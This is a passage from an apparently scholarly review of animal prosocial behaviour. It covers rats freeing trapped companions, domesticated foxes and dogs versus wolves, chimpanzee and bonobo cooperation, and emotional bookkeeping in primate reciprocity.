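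This is good evidence that an emotional state contributes to helping, but the comparison with chocolate is imperfect. Rats injected with salt water opened the door for chocolate only twice in 12 days, so midazolam raised rats' interest in chocolate, perhaps by making food taste better or by making them less afraid of the open centre of the arena. A drug that changes how much a rat wants food may also change how much it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues argue that a rat looking for company would have opened the door despite the drug, but they did not test whether drugged rats would open a door to reach a companion that was in no trouble. Isolated mice seek company partly because being alone is unpleasant, so a calming drug might also weaken the desire for company.

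### Distress that helps and distress that disables

Some distress may be necessary for helping, but more distress does not make rats help sooner. In another part of the drug study, the experimenters taped the tube shut for 40 minutes and measured how much the stress hormone corticosterone rose in the free rats. They then gave the same rats the usual 12 days of testing. The rats whose hormone had risen most were the slowest to open the door, and the rise accounted for about half of the variation in average opening times. The trapped rats' hormone levels did not predict how soon their companions freed them.

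Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that helping follows an inverted U, because rats that feel too little have no reason to act and those that feel too much are unable to. They inferred this curve from a drug experiment and a hormone measurement, which capture slightly different things, and they did not raise the rats' distress step by step. Other work fits the high-distress side of the curve. Rodents that watch another animal receive electric shocks often freeze, and *Pro-social preference in an automated operant two-choice reward task* notes that they seem to freeze more if they have had shocks themselves. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, cite an experiment that first used a cylinder so narrow that the rat inside could not turn. The trapped rats struggled, urinated and defecated. The free rats kept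 away from the cylinder and never pressed the lever that would have released the trapped rats.

A rat that catches strong alarm from a trapped companion freezes or flees, as it would if it were in danger itself, and neither response helps the companion. A mildly alarmed rat can still approach the tube and bite and push at it until the door opens, which is how rats learn what the door does. This would explain why, in the 2011 experiment, the rats that learned to open the door had been quicker to approach the edge of an open cage beforehand.

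In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church found that a rat would stop pressing a bar for food while another rat was getting shocks. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* lists this among the early signs of empathy in rats, but the rat may have stopped because it was frozen with fear. In a 1962 experiment, rats pressed a bar more often when this lowered a companion dangling from a hoist. That result is harder to explain by freezing because the rats had to act.

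Distress can also make an animal leave, and the tube test is badly suited to detecting this. The free rat can retreat to the wall but cannot leave the arena, so opening the door may be the best way to end its own discomfort. The 2011 paper concludes that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Giving the free rat an easy exit would help distinguish personal distress from concern for the companion.

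### Which rats they help

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) varied which rats were trapped in the tube. The free rats were all Sprague-Dawley, a white strain, and some of the trapped rats were Long-Evans, a black-and-white strain.

| Whom the free white rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open |
|---|---|---|
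| White rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| White rats | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A black-and-white rat, for two weeks in the past | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats, from birth | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
| Black-and-white rats, from birth | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

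Rats evidently have no inborn preference for helping their own strain. White rats raised by black-and-white mothers helped black-and-white strangers and ignored white ones. The only exception was also the only rat in its group that had spent time with white pups after its eyes opened. After two weeks with one black-and-white cagemate, white rats also helped others of that strain. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* reports that adolescent rats treat both strains alike, so the bias seems to develop with age.

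Understanding alone doesn't easily explain this, because a strange rat in the tube is just as trapped as a familiar one. But the groups were small, and there is a simpler explanation than a lack of sympathy. Rats that did not learn to open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out, so they may have left the door shut because they were afraid of the other rat.

### Relief or company

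Opening the door also gives the free rat company. Alan Silberberg, a psychologist at American University, and his colleagues argued in 2014 that rats open it for this reason and need not care about the other rat's distress. Their explanation could also explain the strain results, since a rat may want only the company of familiar strains.

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason had anticipated the objection. In one of their 2011 tests, the trapped rat could leave only into a separate arena, where the free rat could not join it. Nine rats kept opening the door for about four weeks, and the same rats gradually stopped when the tube was empty. However, all nine had first learned to open the door when it let the two rats meet. Two research groups, including Nugroho and colleagues, whose team includes Silberberg, found that rats that start with the separated version do not keep opening the door.

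On this view, the 2011 rats may have kept up a habit they had learned because it brought them company. Such habits do occur. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) found that rats which had repeatedly freed a companion kept opening the box when it was empty. But the 2011 rats stopped opening the empty box, which does not fit well with that finding.

Other researchers replaced the tube with a pool of water. Rats opened a door to let a soaked companion reach dry ground, but did not open it when the pool was dry and the companion comfortable. This looks like strong evidence that the rats were relieving distress, because the companion offered the same company in both cases, but a dry pool would also remove any attraction to the water. Rats in a maze used by Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues also preferred to release a wet rat over a dry one, and five further experiments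 traced this preference to contact with the released rat and the attraction of being near a pool.

The most direct answer so far comes from Ben-Ami Bartal's own laboratory. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) put a perforated divider in the arena from the first day, so that the freed rat always came out on the other side. Five of eight rats learned to free a cagemate and four of eight learned to free a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, while none of eight learned to open an empty tube. In a second, larger set of rats, 31 of 56 learned to free the companion, even though opening the door put it further away.

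This contradicts the earlier claim that rats will not learn without the prospect of contact. It also suggests that at least part of the rats' reluctance to free strangers in the strain experiments was probably wariness of meeting them, since rats freed a stranger that could not reach them about as often as they freed a cagemate. The result is open to dispute because the rats could still sniff each other through the holes in the divider, a rat counted as a helper if it opened the door in as few as a third of its sessions, and the laboratory has a stake in the outcome.

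Ruzal and colleagues then returned to the version with contact and suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area near the front of the brain. They gave rats a gene for an artificial receptor in this area, so that a drug could quieten the cells carrying it. Eight rats received the drug in some of their first sessions. They sniffed and followed the freed companion less, but five of them still learned to open the door. A treatment can therefore weaken a rat's interest in company while leaving its helping largely intact.

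About half of rats free a trapped companion even when the two cannot meet afterwards, so company cannot be the whole explanation. It is probably part of it, because the share was nearer three quarters when the rats could meet.

Silberberg's group has since also questioned whether the tube distresses a rat at all. Rats burrow, and a tube resembles a tunnel. Nugroho and colleagues describe rats that spent ten minutes locked in a tube, came out, and then learned to press a lever to get back in. In their own experiment, they locked rats in a tube on four days and left it open on the fifth. That day, the rats spent more time in or near the tube than chance would predict. But a rat that likes an open tube may still dislike being locked in one. In 2011, recordings made with a trapped rat present contained alarm calls about 15% of the time, compared with 3 to 5% for an empty tube or a toy. The trapped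 rat is therefore probably somewhat but not severely distressed, which is the level at which the inverted U would predict the most help.

### Mice and unconscious companions

In 2025, the laboratories of Li Zhang at the University of Southern California and Weizhe Hong at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave mice an anaesthetised companion instead of one trapped in a tube. The mice sniffed and groomed it. In Zhang's experiments they then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue, which helped open its airway, and companions treated this way woke sooner. Mice did this more for familiar companions and stopped once the companion began to move.

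Zhang's laboratory found that the mice needed working oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus to perform the more forceful actions. Hong's laboratory changed how much mice groomed an unresponsive companion by manipulating neurons in the medial amygdala, a region that processes social signals. If the mice had wanted only company, they should have become more interested when their partner woke up. Instead they stopped, which counts against that explanation. But oxytocin also contributes to a lonely mouse's search for contact, so the need for it does not show that the mouse is concerned about its partner. The fact that partners woke sooner also does not show that the mice were trying to wake them.

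### Rescue in ants

Ants also rescue one another. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and her colleagues tied down an ant of the species *Cataglyphis cursor* with nylon thread and partly buried it in sand. Its nestmates dug and carried away the sand and bit at the thread. They did not do this for ants from other colonies or for a nestmate that was motionless from cold. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of such studies, describes rats' digging and biting around the tube as strikingly similar to the ants' behavior.

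A chemical signal from the struggling ant could trigger the digging, and would explain why a chilled nestmate gets no help. Such a signal less easily explains how the ants direct their bites to the thread, but even that doesn't require assuming that they share the victim's distress. An animal can therefore put effort into helping, choose whom to help and aim its actions precisely without giving any evidence of emotion. This undercuts much of what made the 2011 experiment famous, because the rats' door-opening has the same three features.

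The case for emotion in rats therefore depends less on their opening the door than on what changes their willingness to open it, especially midazolam. Watching ants dig cannot rule out emotion-like states in them either. A fair comparison would require calming ants without impairing their ability to dig for food, then testing whether they still dig for a nestmate.

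## Tame foxes, dogs, wolves and apes: temperament against understanding

A badly frightened rat freezes instead of helping. Fear can also prevent cooperation more simply, because two animals that are afraid of each other, or likely to fight, will not work side by side, however well each understands the task.

Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello used this idea to explain why dogs get on so well with people. If a person hides food in one of two containers and points to the right one, dogs tend to choose it, but chimpanzees find this surprisingly hard. In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs*, Hare, Brown and colleagues (2002) found the skill in puppies only a few weeks old, even ones that had spent little time with people, but not in wolves that people had raised. They concluded that domestication had selected dogs for social understanding.

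Three years later, in *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005), Hare and Tomasello proposed the emotional reactivity hypothesis instead. Emotional reactivity is how readily an animal responds with fear or aggression. The hypothesis is that domestication selected for less fear of people and less aggression towards them, and that skill with gestures was a by-product. The dog's ancestors would have already been able to read one another, but were too frightened of people, or too uninterested in them, to use the ability with them. Once dogs used it regularly, selection could improve it, but the hypothesis does not depend on this. On this account, fear and aggression only hinder an animal's use of its social skills, whereas distress seems to move a rat to help.

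### Foxes bred for tameness

In the 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. His staff scored each fox on how readily it approached a person at the front of its pen and whether it bit when the person tried to touch it. Scientific American's *Man's new best friend?* explains that they bred fewer than 20% of each generation, choosing the least fearful and least aggressive, and allowed the foxes only brief contact with people so that any tameness would be inherited rather than learned. They bred another line for fear and aggression, and kept a control line not selected for behaviour towards people.

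The team called the friendliest pups "elite". These pups actively sought human company. Lyudmila Trut, a biologist who helped lead the experiment, wrote in 1999 that 18% of pups were elite by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time she wrote, as quoted by PBS.

Nobody had bred these foxes to understand gestures, so they could be used to test whether the skill needs selection of its own. If it does, tame foxes should be no better at it than controls. In 2005 Hare, Trut and their colleagues compared 17 tame kits with 17 control kits. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the tests, which used toys and pointing. The tame kits followed human gestures better than the control kits and about as well as dog puppies. *Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2017) adds that the two lines were equally motivated in further checks.

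In the pointing test, a tame fox could have chosen correctly just by going to the experimenter's hand, without understanding that the gesture was about food. The experimenter stretched out an arm towards the container with the food, and Belyaev's team had spent decades selecting foxes that come up to human hands.

Other critics have questioned the foxes' origins. In 2019 The Scientist reported on a paper that challenged both the experiment and the "domestication syndrome", the idea that floppy ears, spotted coats and curly tails appear when an animal becomes tame. Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, not from the wild. They traced back to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the nineteenth century and had already favoured tame ones and unusual coats. This seriously weakens the claim that selection for tameness alone changed how the foxes look. It matters much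 less for the gesture result, because the control foxes also came from farmed stock. A bigger problem for that result is that Belyaev's team bred only one tame line. In a small population some traits become common by chance, and without a second tame line there is no way to tell whether skill with gestures was one of them.

### Chimpanzees that know the task but will not do it

The nearest thing to tameness among apes is social tolerance, which researchers usually measure by how willing two animals are to feed close together. In 2006 Alicia Melis, Hare and Tomasello measured it in 16 pairs of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, then gave them an updated version of Crawford's rope task. Food lay out of reach on a long platform. A single rope ran through loops on the platform, and both ends lay inside the chimpanzees' room, too far apart for one animal to hold both. If only one chimpanzee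 pulled, the rope slid out of the loops and the platform did not move.

Pairs that shared food outside the test usually cooperated without training, while pairs that did not share rarely cooperated. When the experimenters then gave successful chimpanzees a new, less tolerant partner, the chimpanzees stopped cooperating, even when the food was in two separate dishes so that each animal could have its own share. Since they already knew how the rope worked and only the partner had changed, this is the clearest evidence in the debate that understanding a task is not enough for cooperation.

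The tolerant pairs also showed how much chimpanzees understand about cooperation. *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task* (Hare, Melis and colleagues, 2007) describes a later experiment in which these chimpanzees recruited a partner when they needed one to get the food and preferred a skilful partner to a clumsy one. An experimenter who had tested only intolerant pairs would probably have concluded that chimpanzees cannot understand how a partner is useful.

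### Bonobos and the hunting hypothesis

Bonobos and chimpanzees are equally closely related to people. Observers had long described bonobos as more relaxed around food, but only chimpanzees were known to hunt together. Hare and colleagues used this contrast to compare two explanations. Under the hunting hypothesis, chimpanzees should be better at a joint task because group hunting has given them practice at it or a talent for it. Under the emotional reactivity hypothesis, bonobos should be better when the food is easy for one animal to grab, and the two species should do equally well when it is easy to share.

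| Food on the platform | Hunting hypothesis | Emotional reactivity hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dishes, easy to share | Chimpanzees do better | No difference | No clear difference |
| One dish, easy to monopolise | Chimpanzees do better | Bonobos do better | Bonobos did better |

Hare and colleagues first checked that bonobos were more tolerant than chimpanzees. Ten pairs of bonobos fed together in an average of 4.4 trials out of six, while 16 pairs of chimpanzees did so in 2.8. The gap was wider when all the food was in one dish, where bonobos fed together in an average of 2.4 trials out of four and chimpanzees in one. The bonobos also played and had sexual contact during these tests. The chimpanzees did not fight much, but they seemed to avoid each other.

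With food in both dishes, 4 of 8 bonobo pairs and 11 of 16 chimpanzee pairs solved the rope task at least once in six trials. (Hare later wrote that only a small minority of chimpanzee pairs are tolerant enough to work for food they can share, which is hard to reconcile with 11 of 16.) A year later, the researchers tested six pairs of each species again, with the food either in both dishes or in only one. The chimpanzees were among the most tolerant in their group, and five of the six pairs had practised the task in other experiments, whereas the bonobos had had only a brief warm-up. The two species again did about equally well with two dishes, but bonobos did better with one. When pairs succeeded with one dish, one chimpanzee always took at least 93% of the food, while no bonobo took more than 68%. A low-ranking chimpanzee may therefore refuse to pull because it has worked out that it will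 get nothing, and not necessarily because it is afraid.

The experiment was small. Bonobos kept their advantage when each ape got a new partner, but that result misses the usual standard of statistical significance unless the test counts only differences in the predicted direction. Each species came from a single sanctuary, so differences in upbringing could have contributed to the gap between them. Still, the hunting hypothesis failed in both conditions, even though the chimpanzees' greater experience should have favored it.

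### Dogs and wolves with their own kind

The emotional reactivity hypothesis was originally about how dogs treat people. In 2012 Hare and two colleagues extended it, arguing that domestication had also made dogs more tolerant of one another. Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi, who help to run the Wolf Science Center in Austria, disagree. In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* (2015), they point out that wolves raise pups, hunt large prey and defend territory together. They propose that dogs inherited their cooperative abilities from wolves and needed only to become comfortable around people, a view they call the canine cooperation hypothesis.

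| Hypothesis | Cooperation with people | Cooperation with their own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactivity, as proposed in 2005 | Dogs do better | Little difference |
| Emotional reactivity, as extended in 2012 | Dogs do better | Dogs do better |
| Canine cooperation | Wolves can do it too, if they grow up with people | Wolves do at least as well |

Separating these requires comparing dogs and wolves raised the same way. The centre's staff hand-raise both from the first ten days of life and then keep them in packs. In *Testing the myth*, Range, Ritter and Virányi (2015) put pairs of pack-mates, drawn from nine wolves and eight dogs, in a room with a bowl of meat or one large bone. Among the dogs, the higher-ranking animal fed alone for longer and made most of the threats, while the lower-ranking one gave way. Rank made no such difference among the wolves, and a low-ranking wolf would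 growl at its superior and carry on eating.

Range and colleagues conclude that wolves were more tolerant than dogs, but this depends on how tolerance is defined. They recorded 185 threats and attacks by wolves in 126 sessions and 92 by dogs in 134, so the wolves quarrelled about twice as often. Dogs were also more likely to share a bone in silence. The argument for calling the wolves more tolerant is that both partners could threaten and both could eat, whereas the dogs may have been quieter only because the low-ranking ones were intimidated. *The influence of social relationship on food tolerance in wolves and dogs* describes later tests in which dogs fed together peacefully in 97% of trials and wolves in 83%. Wolves therefore seem about as tolerant as dogs, and nothing in these numbers suggests that domestication made dogs much gentler with one another.

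The difference in cooperation is much larger. In 2017 a group at the same centre gave the rope task to wolves and dogs. The wolves often succeeded and the dogs almost never did. The dogs rarely worked at the apparatus at the same time, and the researchers suspected that they were avoiding a quarrel over the food. *The Indispensable Dog*, a review, notes that pet dogs in another experiment solved the task after a lot of training, but their owners may have taught them to tolerate each other at home. *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* reports that the centre's dogs became a little more tolerant and successful when paired with a dog that already knew the task, but still did much worse than the wolves. Household dogs also have little enthusiasm for this kind of work, according to *Pet dogs prefer to work alone than to engage in a challenging cooperative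 task with conspecifics* (2026).

These results contradict the 2012 extension of the hypothesis and fit poorly with the 2005 version, which predicted little difference. They partly support the explanation that failed in apes, because here the species that hunts in groups did better. Free-ranging dogs mostly scavenge, and females usually raise their pups with little or no help. If dogs failed because low-ranking animals kept away from high-ranking ones, then tolerance limits cooperation in dogs as it does in chimpanzees. But pairs of dogs ate together peacefully in 97% of trials and still could not pull a rope together, so they must also be short of something else, such as attention to each other or interest in working as a pair.

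### Wolves that follow human gestures

If the ancestors of dogs could already read social signals, a wolf that is not afraid of people should be able to use human signals. Hare's group found in 2002 that human-raised wolves could not, but later work with more intensively socialised wolves found that they could. Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, tested hand-reared animals of several ages. At eight weeks, wolves did as well as dogs when the person's finger came close to the right container. At four months, they did worse than pet dogs when the person pointed from further away. As adults, socialised wolves did as well as dogs without special training. The wolves took longer than the dogs to make eye contact and struggled more when held, and the wolf pups also bit their handler more.

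Range and Virányi tested how closely wolves watch what a person does. In a meadow, a familiar person either hid a dead chick while the animal watched or only pretended to. Both wolves and dogs searched differently in the two cases, and the wolves told them apart as well as the dogs did. Wolves also followed a person's gaze around a barrier, moving to where they could see what the person was looking at. Results were similar in the rope task, where both species succeed with a human partner. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* reports that they differ mainly in who takes the initiative.

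Socialisation appears to affect an individual wolf in the same way that domestication affected dogs, and if it works by reducing fear, that supports the 2005 hypothesis. But a wolf that grows up with people also gets months of practice at reading them, and none of these experiments separates the effect of that practice from the effect of reduced fear.

### Dog and wolf puppies

Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs*, came closer by testing animals before they had much time to learn. They gave 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies, all 5 to 18 weeks old, separate tests of temperament and cognition. The wolf puppies had far more contact with people before testing, so practice should have favoured them.

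The dog puppies were nevertheless more attracted to people, made more eye contact and followed gestures better. In the gesture tests, 17 of 31 dog puppies chose correctly more often than chance would explain, but none of 26 wolf puppies did. The two species were equally drawn to familiar objects and did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control that involved no communication with people.

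This favours the emotional reactivity hypothesis over the idea that domestication made dogs cleverer in general, because the dogs outperformed wolves only on tasks involving people. It also makes practice an unlikely explanation for the dogs' skill. It does less to settle whether that skill is a by-product of selection on temperament. Dogs differed from wolves in both temperament and gesture-reading, but selection could have acted on each separately, as Hare's group had first assumed in 2002. The puppies were not tested on cooperation with their own species, so the results are compatible with all of Range and Virányi's findings.

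The results also suggest that domestication did more than reduce fear and aggression. An animal without fear might ignore people, but these puppies sought them out, as the elite foxes had. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills*, a review, cites work in which dog puppies showed attachment to their caregivers and wolf puppies did not, even after similar socialisation. Domestication may therefore have added a desire for human company, though, as with Harlow's infants, that desire need not include any wish to help.

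### Fearful children

Hare extends the argument to people, proposing that humans domesticated themselves. On his account, natural selection favoured individuals who were less aggressive within their group, and the resulting tolerance let them use their intelligence together. If low emotional reactivity makes a species cooperative, humans should be unusually fearless for an ape.

In *The human fear paradox*, Grossmann (2022) cites an experiment in which children aged two and a half were considerably more fearful than chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. He proposes the "fearful ape hypothesis" that fearfulness helped humans to cooperate. Human mothers rely on others to help raise their children, and in traditional societies these others provide about 43% of an infant's care on average. A child who shows fear gets more attention and protection, and so is more likely to survive. Grossmann argues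 that fearful children also grow into adults who are quicker to notice fear in others, which moves them to approach and help.

The first half of this is plausible, since frightened children run to a caregiver, as Bowlby described. The second half is harder to establish. Grossmann relies mainly on studies that link fearfulness in children with sensitivity to other people's fear and with cooperative behaviour. Those links could exist even if fear played no part in the evolution of human cooperation. He also admits that other primates catch each other's fear too, and that the mechanism also requires a motive to care for whoever is afraid. Without that motive, an observer who catches another's fear could run away, as rats do.

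Both hypotheses could still be right, because they use different measures of fear. The experiment that Grossmann cites measured how much each species avoided unfamiliar objects and people, while the chimpanzee experiments measured how well two animals that knew each other could share food. A shy animal may be wary of strangers but relaxed with companions, and fear of the outside world might even make it stay closer to them. In the experiment with children, the apes that behaved most like the children were bonobos, the more tolerant species in Hare's work. Grossmann's argument therefore refutes the simple claim that cooperative species are fearless, but an animal may still cooperate best with partners it does not fear.

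### What temperament leaves out

In nearly all these experiments, the animal gets food by cooperating, so hunger or greed is enough to motivate it. *Wolves, but not dogs, are prosocial in a touch screen task* describes a test that removed this motive. Nine wolves and six dogs with the same upbringing could touch a screen to deliver food to another animal while getting nothing themselves. The wolves gave more to a pack-mate than in a control condition where the pack-mate could not reach the food. The dogs showed no such difference, and neither did the wolves when the other animal came from outside their pack. The samples are very small, and some pet dogs have been generous in other experiments. But if low fear and aggression were enough to make an animal generous, the dogs, as the domesticated species, should have given more than the wolves.

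Temperament does not give an animal skill either. Range and Virányi (2014), in *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, had six-month-old animals watch a dog open a box. The wolves then readily opened it themselves. The dogs failed, even though thousands of years of selection had made them tamer. Even under the emotional reactivity hypothesis, the foxes and dogs inherited their ability to read social signals, and becoming tame only let them use it on people. Tomasello's later work gives temperament an even smaller role, because he came to think that chimpanzees most lack the human ability to form shared goals.

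Temperament therefore seems to determine whether an animal can use its existing motives and abilities with a particular partner. Two hungry chimpanzees that tolerate each other will pull the rope together, but a chimpanzee moved to a partner it cannot tolerate will stop, even though it knows what to do. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a tolerant chimpanzee would keep pulling if all the food went to its partner.

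## How monkeys, chimpanzees and vampire bats return favours

Two tolerant chimpanzees will pull a rope together because both get fed at once. Returning a favour is harder to explain, because one animal helps now and the other may never help in return. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, showed how natural selection could favour such exchanges between unrelated individuals, and proposed that emotions regulate them in people. Liking leads a person to help those likely to reciprocate. Gratitude moves the recipient to give something back, anger discourages cheating, and guilt pushes a cheat to make amends before the partnership ends. Trivers also listed dishonesty and hypocrisy among the adaptations, since a cheat can benefit by faking gratitude or guilt.

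Trivers's list describes humans. A monkey or a bat might return favours without anything like gratitude, perhaps by keeping accounts.

### Keeping count

In calculated reciprocity, an animal remembers what it has given to and received from each partner, and bases its next favour on the balance. In *Why be nice?*, Stevens and Hauser (2004) argue that few animals, if any, have the patience, number sense and memory for this.

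They measure patience by how quickly a reward loses value as it moves into the future. If *A* is the size of a reward and *D* the delay, its present value is

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where a larger *k* means less patience. Experiments with food put *k* at 0.67 per second for pigeons and 0.17 per second for rats. A reward ten seconds away is therefore worth 13% of its full value to a pigeon and 37% to a rat. For people choosing between sums of money, *k* is about 0.014 per month, so money ten months away keeps 88% of its value. If the rats' formula held for as long as an hour, a favour returned after that time would have to be more than 600 times as large as the original to be worth it.

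Number sense is also limited. A rat trained to press a key four times for food usually gets it right, but one that has to press 24 times may stop anywhere between 20 and 30. Rhesus monkeys reliably choose the larger of two small amounts of food, but above about four items they can do so only when the difference is big. An animal could thus repay one banana with one banana, but in a larger exchange it could easily get back less than it gave without noticing. Memory is a problem even for people. Volunteers who had to play a memory game between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma switched to a strategy that required them to remember less.

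Stevens and Hauser describe two experiments that gave mixed results. Blue jays cooperated consistently only when their partner played tit-for-tat and the food piled up over several rounds before they could eat it, which reduced the advantage of taking a reward at once. Tamarins, which are small monkeys, pulled a tool to feed a partner more often if that partner always did the same for them, but they did so less than half the time and gave less as each game went on.

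This is a strong case against exact accounts, but an animal may not need them to return favours. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which pairs of nesting flycatchers had one pair of neighbours that had helped them drive off an owl and another that had not. When both pairs of neighbours faced an owl, 30 of 32 pairs went to the neighbours that had helped them, two stayed at their nests, and none helped the other neighbours. The birds had to remember who had helped them, but did not have to work out how much help they owed.

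### A lasting feeling instead of a record

The primatologists Gabriele Schino and Filippo Aureli proposed that primates return favours by emotional bookkeeping. It works in four steps:

1. A partner does the animal a favour, such as grooming it, and the animal feels better.
2. Some of that good feeling becomes attached to the partner as a lasting attitude.
3. The attitude fades slowly and grows again with each new favour.
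4. When the animal next chooses whom to groom or support, it tends to choose the partner it likes best.

The animal has to recognise individuals, but it does not need to remember who did what and when. *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* points out that it does not need to expect repayment either. Nor does it need the patience to wait for a later reward, because grooming a companion it likes can be pleasant at once.

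In an example with invented numbers, a monkey's liking for each of three partners falls by 20% every day. After each day's loss, being groomed adds 0.20 and being supported in a fight adds 0.30. Partner A is an old friend who does nothing for her over three days. Partner B grooms her every day, and partner C supports her once, on the first day.

| | Liking for A | Liking for B | Liking for C |
|---|---|---|---|
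| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After day 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| After day 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| After day 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

For two days she still prefers A, although A has given her nothing in that time. On the third day she switches to B. If she had counted only the latest favours, she would have switched on the first day. Grooming and support in a fight also add to the same liking, so she can compare B with C without working out how many minutes of grooming equal support in a fight.

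### A simulated group of macaques

*The EMO-Model* (Evers, de Vries and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer simulation of emotional bookkeeping in 20 macaque-like animals living together for two years. Each animal's anxiety rises when it is attacked, and its satisfaction rises during grooming and fades within an hour afterwards. An anxious or unsatisfied animal is more likely to groom, so low satisfaction works much like a drive.

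Two further variables influence how an animal treats each of the others. FEAR is the difference in rank between the two animals and never changes. An animal submits to those it fears and is less likely to attack them. LIKE starts at zero for every other animal and depends on grooming received. Ten minutes of grooming can raise LIKE to its maximum, and it falls by half after a day without more grooming.

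Evers and colleagues then varied selectivity, or how much LIKE matters when an animal chooses whom to groom. In the table below, a reciprocity score of 1 means that every animal gives most to those that give it most. An evenness score of 1 means that each animal grooms all the others equally.

| Selectivity | Reciprocity of grooming | Evenness of grooming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LIKE ignored) | −0.10 | 0.96 |
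| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Real macaques, average | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Real macaques, range | −0.02 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.86 |

None of the simulated animals keeps a record of favours, but they still return grooming as long as the model includes LIKE. No setting matches the averages of real macaques for both reciprocity and choosiness about partners. At 0.50 the animals are about as reciprocal as real macaques but groom almost everyone, and at 0.99 they are as choosy as real macaques but too reciprocal. Only the settings of 0.90 and 0.95 give results within the range of real macaques on both measures.

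The model reproduced 26 of the 30 patterns that Evers and colleagues compared with real macaques, and it reproduced the other four only at some settings. Its low-ranking animals received more aggression, groomed others more and looked around more often, and animals of similar rank stayed close together. However, nearly all the patterns involving rank also appeared when the animals ignored LIKE, so they are much stronger evidence for the model's treatment of rank and fear than for emotional bookkeeping. At high selectivity, low-ranking animals received more grooming than high-ranking ones, which observers do not see in real macaques.

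Later simulations narrowed the claim further. *Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity Are Necessary* reports that simulated animals with fixed attitudes also groom reciprocally, but only in a few pairs that are all much alike. Changing attitudes produce a wider variety of partnerships, including some that similarity in rank cannot explain. According to *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, reciprocal grooming appears in the model only if the animals are very selective and LIKE fades neither too fast nor too slowly. The simulations therefore show that feelings could serve as a record of favours under fairly narrow conditions, but they don't show that this happens in living monkeys.

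### Sharing and grooming among real primates

In 2008, Schino and Aureli published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier work) covering 48 groups of female primates from 22 species. Females gave the most grooming to the companions that groomed them most. Where researchers knew the animals' maternal relatives, kinship did not explain this pattern.

A balance of this kind can arise without repayment. If two monkeys like sitting together, they will often groom each other, and their grooming will look like an exchange. De Waal calls this symmetry-based reciprocity. To rule it out, a researcher has to show that an animal gives more than usual after receiving more than usual from the same partner.

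De Waal (2000), in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, tested 16 pairs of females. A mesh partition separated the two monkeys. One had apple for 20 minutes, and then the other had carrot for 20 minutes. The owner could sit far from the mesh and eat all the food, or sit close enough for her partner to reach through and take some. Each pair took the test six times, always in the same order, and de Waal compared each test with that pair's average. When the first monkey had let her partner take more than usual, the partner let her take more in return. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

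The monkeys left more pieces of food near the mesh when nobody was on the other side, so they were not simply careless with it. But de Waal doubts that they kept count. He suggests that each monkey mirrored her partner's attitude, so that tolerance led to tolerance, and he calls this attitudinal reciprocity. It resembles emotional bookkeeping over a much shorter period. He also admits that the two monkeys might have been on better terms than usual that day for some other reason. He could have ruled this out by controlling how much food passed between them in the first half, but he did not.

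De Waal found a similar result in chimpanzees in 1997, with grooming and food as the two favours. After one chimpanzee had groomed another, the groomed animal was more willing than usual to share food with the groomer, but no more willing to share with anyone else. If grooming had only put it in a good mood, it would have been more generous to everyone.

### Weak results over short intervals

Many experiments on quick repayment have found little or none. Suchak (2010), in *Capuchin Monkeys Cooperate with Strangers*, tested 12 capuchins on a task in which they could choose to benefit a partner. They did not learn to base their choices on what the partner had done. Ballesta, Reymond and Duhamel (2019), in *Short-Term Reciprocity in Macaque’s Social Decision-Making*, let pairs of macaques take turns deciding whether the other got juice or an unpleasant puff of air. The monkeys repaid air puffs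 but not juice, which looks more like the anger Trivers described than the gratitude, and they did so only if they had seen the partner make the decision.

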